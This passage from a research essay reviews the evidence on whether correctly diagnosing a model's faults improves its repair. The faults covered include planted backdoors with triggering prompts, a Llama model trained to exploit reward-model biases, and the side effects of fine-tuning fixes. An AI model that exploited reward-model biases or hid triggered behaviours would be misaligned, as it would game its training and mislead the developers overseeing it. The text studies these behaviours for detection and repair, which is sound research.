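The agent repaired 115 of 124 models after a correct diagnosis, 8 of 25 after a partly correct one, and none of 13 after a wrong one. With only 13 wrong diagnoses, the true success rate after a wrong one could be as high as about 21%. Even at that rate, if a fully correct diagnosis and a wrong one were equally likely beforehand, a successful repair would make the correct one about 82% likely. Harder faults may have led to both more wrong diagnoses and fewer repairs, but a wrong diagnosis would also lead to the wrong fix, since rotating the filters, for example, does not put box coordinates back in order.

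A repair can count as successful even when a second fault remains. Some image classifiers had two faults, inverted images and wrongly stored weights. Correcting only the inversion gave a recovery of 0.92 to 0.97, which counted as a repair although the weights were still wrong.

Agents sometimes had good evidence for their diagnosis before they tried any repair. For one fault, the researchers had added 6 to a detector's background score. During ordinary training, the changes to the classes' bias terms cancel out, so they should sum to nearly zero. Two of three agents found a sum of 6.03, nearly all of it in the background term, and subtracted it. That sum is much more direct evidence for the diagnosis than an improved score after the repair.

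Most trained-in misbehaviour has no exact fix unless the developer can delete the adapter that caused it. Fine-tuning on good answers is useful for repair, but it changes many behaviours at once, so a successful repair is poor evidence of what caused the misbehaviour.

### What a diagnosis is still good for

A developer who can repair a model without a diagnosis may still need one for other reasons, the best-supported of which is choosing test prompts. Dubiński and colleagues used prompts that resembled the insecure code data to find misalignment that remained after a large repair. The standard questions alone had revealed almost none of it.

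A diagnosis can also suggest tests for behaviours that nobody has seen yet. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. These biases included higher scores for answers with film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. The researchers first trained the model on documents describing all the biases, then left five of them out of its preference training. Preference training on the other biases also made the model exploit those five more often.

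A developer who noticed only the film recommendations might train them away and consider the model repaired. Someone who had discovered the underlying objective would know to test the other biases. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test any repairs, so we don't know whether training against one bias would also remove the others.

The main evidence on narrow triggers comes from the planted backdoors. Pirate training was much more effective against a behaviour when it included the system prompt that caused it, but another kind of untargeted training removed the same behaviour without that prompt. Nobody seems to have compared repairs that used the right trigger with repairs that used a wrong one.

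Preventing recurrence can mean keeping a defect out of the next model or stopping it from returning in the current one. Xiao and Aranguri provide good evidence that the first can be done, since retraining OLMo 2 without data from a few suppliers removed most of its harmful compliance.

There is less evidence that a correct diagnosis stops a defect from returning. Boglioni and colleagues found that unlearning lasts better when it targets the right weights, but this required knowing from the start where the information was stored. For misalignment, there seems to be no experiment comparing how long repairs last after a correct diagnosis with how long they last after a wrong one.

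A diagnosis might also limit side effects by letting a developer change less of the model. Li and colleagues found some support for this in image models. Fine-tuning all the weights of fault-free classifiers reduced their accuracy by 1.9 to 13 points, while the agent left all 21 fault-free models unchanged. But the fine-tuning used only a few hundred images, and a larger or more varied set might have done less damage.

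Even when the diagnosis is correct, a repair can have side effects. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images and was then trained on its own mistakes. Training on bare yes-or-no answers corrected the most mistakes, 84.0%, but also made the model say "yes" too often. On another test, its share of "yes" answers rose from 44.1% to 51.7%, and the share of those that were correct fell from 92.4% to 81.3%. Training on longer corrective answers fixed 3.5 percentage points fewer of the mistakes but avoided this shift.

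No study seems to have compared the side effects of SFT repairs based on right and wrong diagnoses in language models. The wrong-diagnosis experiment could measure these side effects with little extra work, by testing every repaired model's general abilities along with its misalignment rate.
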